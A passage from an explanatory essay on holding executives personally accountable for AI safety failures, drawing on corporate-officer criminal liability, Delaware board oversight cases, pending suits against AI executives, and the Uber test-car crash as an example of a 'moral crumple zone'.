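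*United States v. Park* (1975) extended the reasoning to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the problem to capable people, but he had already received a warning about similar conditions in Philadelphia, which suggested that his system of delegation wasn't working. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. Park was fined $250, but two egg producers later received three-month prison sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the sentences.

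The doctrine is less harsh than it sounds, because an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation can raise that as a defence.

The doctrine would apply to an AI executive only where a suitable criminal statute does. If American regulators treated Tern as a medical device and Larkfield sold a version that broke the device rules, the head of product could face a charge even if she had never heard of the four bad conversations. California's SB 53 instead provides for civil penalties against the developer. Lawmakers could extend the doctrine to frontier AI, but they would first need rules that make violations clear, because it is harder to tell whether a safety case was adequate than whether a warehouse has rats.

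### What directors and officers owe in Delaware

Many large American companies, including OpenAI's business and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts let shareholders sue directors for failing to oversee the company. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million after making illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Carelessness is not enough, so these suits usually fail.

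In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit over a board's oversight of food safety go ahead. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. The court reasoned that food safety was too important to a company that makes only ice cream for the board to leave it entirely to managers.

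A lower court applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety and did not respond properly to the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid it, so the case harmed the directors' reputations more than their finances.

Officers owe a similar duty. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the court held that an officer must gather information about the area they run and pass serious warnings upward. The officer in that case was the company's global head of human resources. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while a head of testing would usually answer only for testing.

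Suppose Larkfield is a Delaware company whose board sees sales figures every month but never receives incident reports. After the overdose, Larkfield pays a large settlement, and shareholders sue the directors to recover it. The outcome would depend heavily on why the board never received the reports.

| What the directors did | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked for safety reports or gave anyone the job of sending them | Blue Bell | The suit goes ahead |
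| Set up a safety committee, which then failed to report to the full board | SolarWinds | The court dismisses the suit |
| Set up regular reports, from which managers left out the complaints | McDonald's | The directors escape, but an officer who hid the complaints in bad faith may not |
| Received the complaints and knowingly ignored them | Boeing | The suit goes ahead |

Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds (second row) in an attack discovered in 2020, after its board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The court still dismissed the suit in 2022, because two committees were responsible for the subject and a poor system did not prove bad faith. It also noted that the directors had not let the company break any law. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, whereas an AI company's failure may look more like a bad business risk, which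 Delaware courts rarely second-guess. Laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act weaken that defence by giving the company specific legal duties.

OpenAI's board had a safety committee at the time of the Hugging Face breach, so a claim that the board had made no effort would probably fail. The test sets a low standard, and only shareholders can bring such a claim. It protects the company from its directors, and any money the shareholders recover goes to Larkfield, not to the customer in hospital.

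### AI cases that name executives

In most American states, a claimant who wants to hold an officer liable for a company's wrong must show that the officer personally took part in it, ordered it or approved it, not just that the officer held a senior post. In several cases, claimants are trying to show that AI executives had this kind of personal role.

| Case or inquiry | Executives | Allegation or subject | State in early December 2026 |
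|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Sam Altman | Overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | Grouped with similar cases in San Francisco |
| Florida's suit | Sam Altman | Personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies | Back in Florida's courts since September |
| Tumbler Ridge complaints | Sam Altman, Chris Lehane | Ratified or made the decision not to call the police | No ruling on the merits |
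| Alabama's inquiry | Sam Altman | The Hugging Face breach | Open in November |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | Released a chatbot they knew to be dangerous to children | Settled in January 2026 |

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues note that Alabama is investigating Altman as well as OpenAI, while California's suit over the same breach names only companies. No court appears to have held an AI executive personally liable for a safety failure.

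OpenAI's rules make some of these claims easier to argue than others. The Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a designee, so a plaintiff challenging a launch made under it can at least start with Altman. GPT-4o, however, came out before the framework's current version. OpenAI has published no comparable rule on who decides whether to call the police. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must prove who made that decision before they can argue it was wrong, and OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved.

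### The driver of the Uber test car

Naming a person may also give a company a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even when that operator had little control.

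On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. A year later, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

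Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez's distraction was the immediate cause and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But they also found problems outside her control. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes whenever its own system was driving. A few months earlier, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, had emailed executives a warning about poor safety practices days before the crash.

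Vasquez was partly at fault, but her case is still a good example of Elish's argument. She was held criminally responsible for the last mistake, while nobody who had made that mistake more likely was. Although a safety driver can brake, she doesn't control whether the company hires a second driver or rewrites the software.

### Authority to match

The best answer to Elish is to hold people accountable only for what they have the authority to control, and to look high enough in the company to find the people who have that authority. The older regimes already partly require this. Park was guilty because he could have fixed the warehouse, and an executive who could not have fixed the problem has a defence. The EU requires drug companies to give their qualified person enough authority over the safety system. An airline's accountable manager must be able to pay for what the rules require.

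At Uber, this would have meant that a named executive with power over crew sizes, braking settings and the test programme had to explain why one tired or bored driver was an adequate safeguard. Vasquez would still have answered for looking at her phone.

Executives might also abuse this condition to avoid blame, by arranging to have little authority on paper or by delegating everything to someone junior. The law should therefore consider the power a person actually used, and senior managers who delegate should still have a duty to check that the work is being done, as Park did. The law should also protect the named person from retaliation, because a chief executive who can dismiss a compliance officer at will may fire her for using her veto.

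Highly autonomous AI makes it harder to match accountability to control, because a manager may have full formal authority over an agent that acts too fast for anyone to supervise. Senior managers could then take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. But unlike a safety driver, they usually chose how much freedom to give the system. If they cannot control an agent at the fifth level of autonomy, it would be reasonable to run it at the fourth, where a person must authorise each decision, or not to use it at all.

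Before anything goes wrong, Larkfield could have each person named in its responsibility matrix state in writing whether they have the information, staff and access to do the job. Anyone who lacked these could refuse the role. The refusal would go to the board, which would have to supply what was missing or give the role to someone more senior. The head of monitoring would presumably refuse, because they would answer for shutdowns without having access to the switch.
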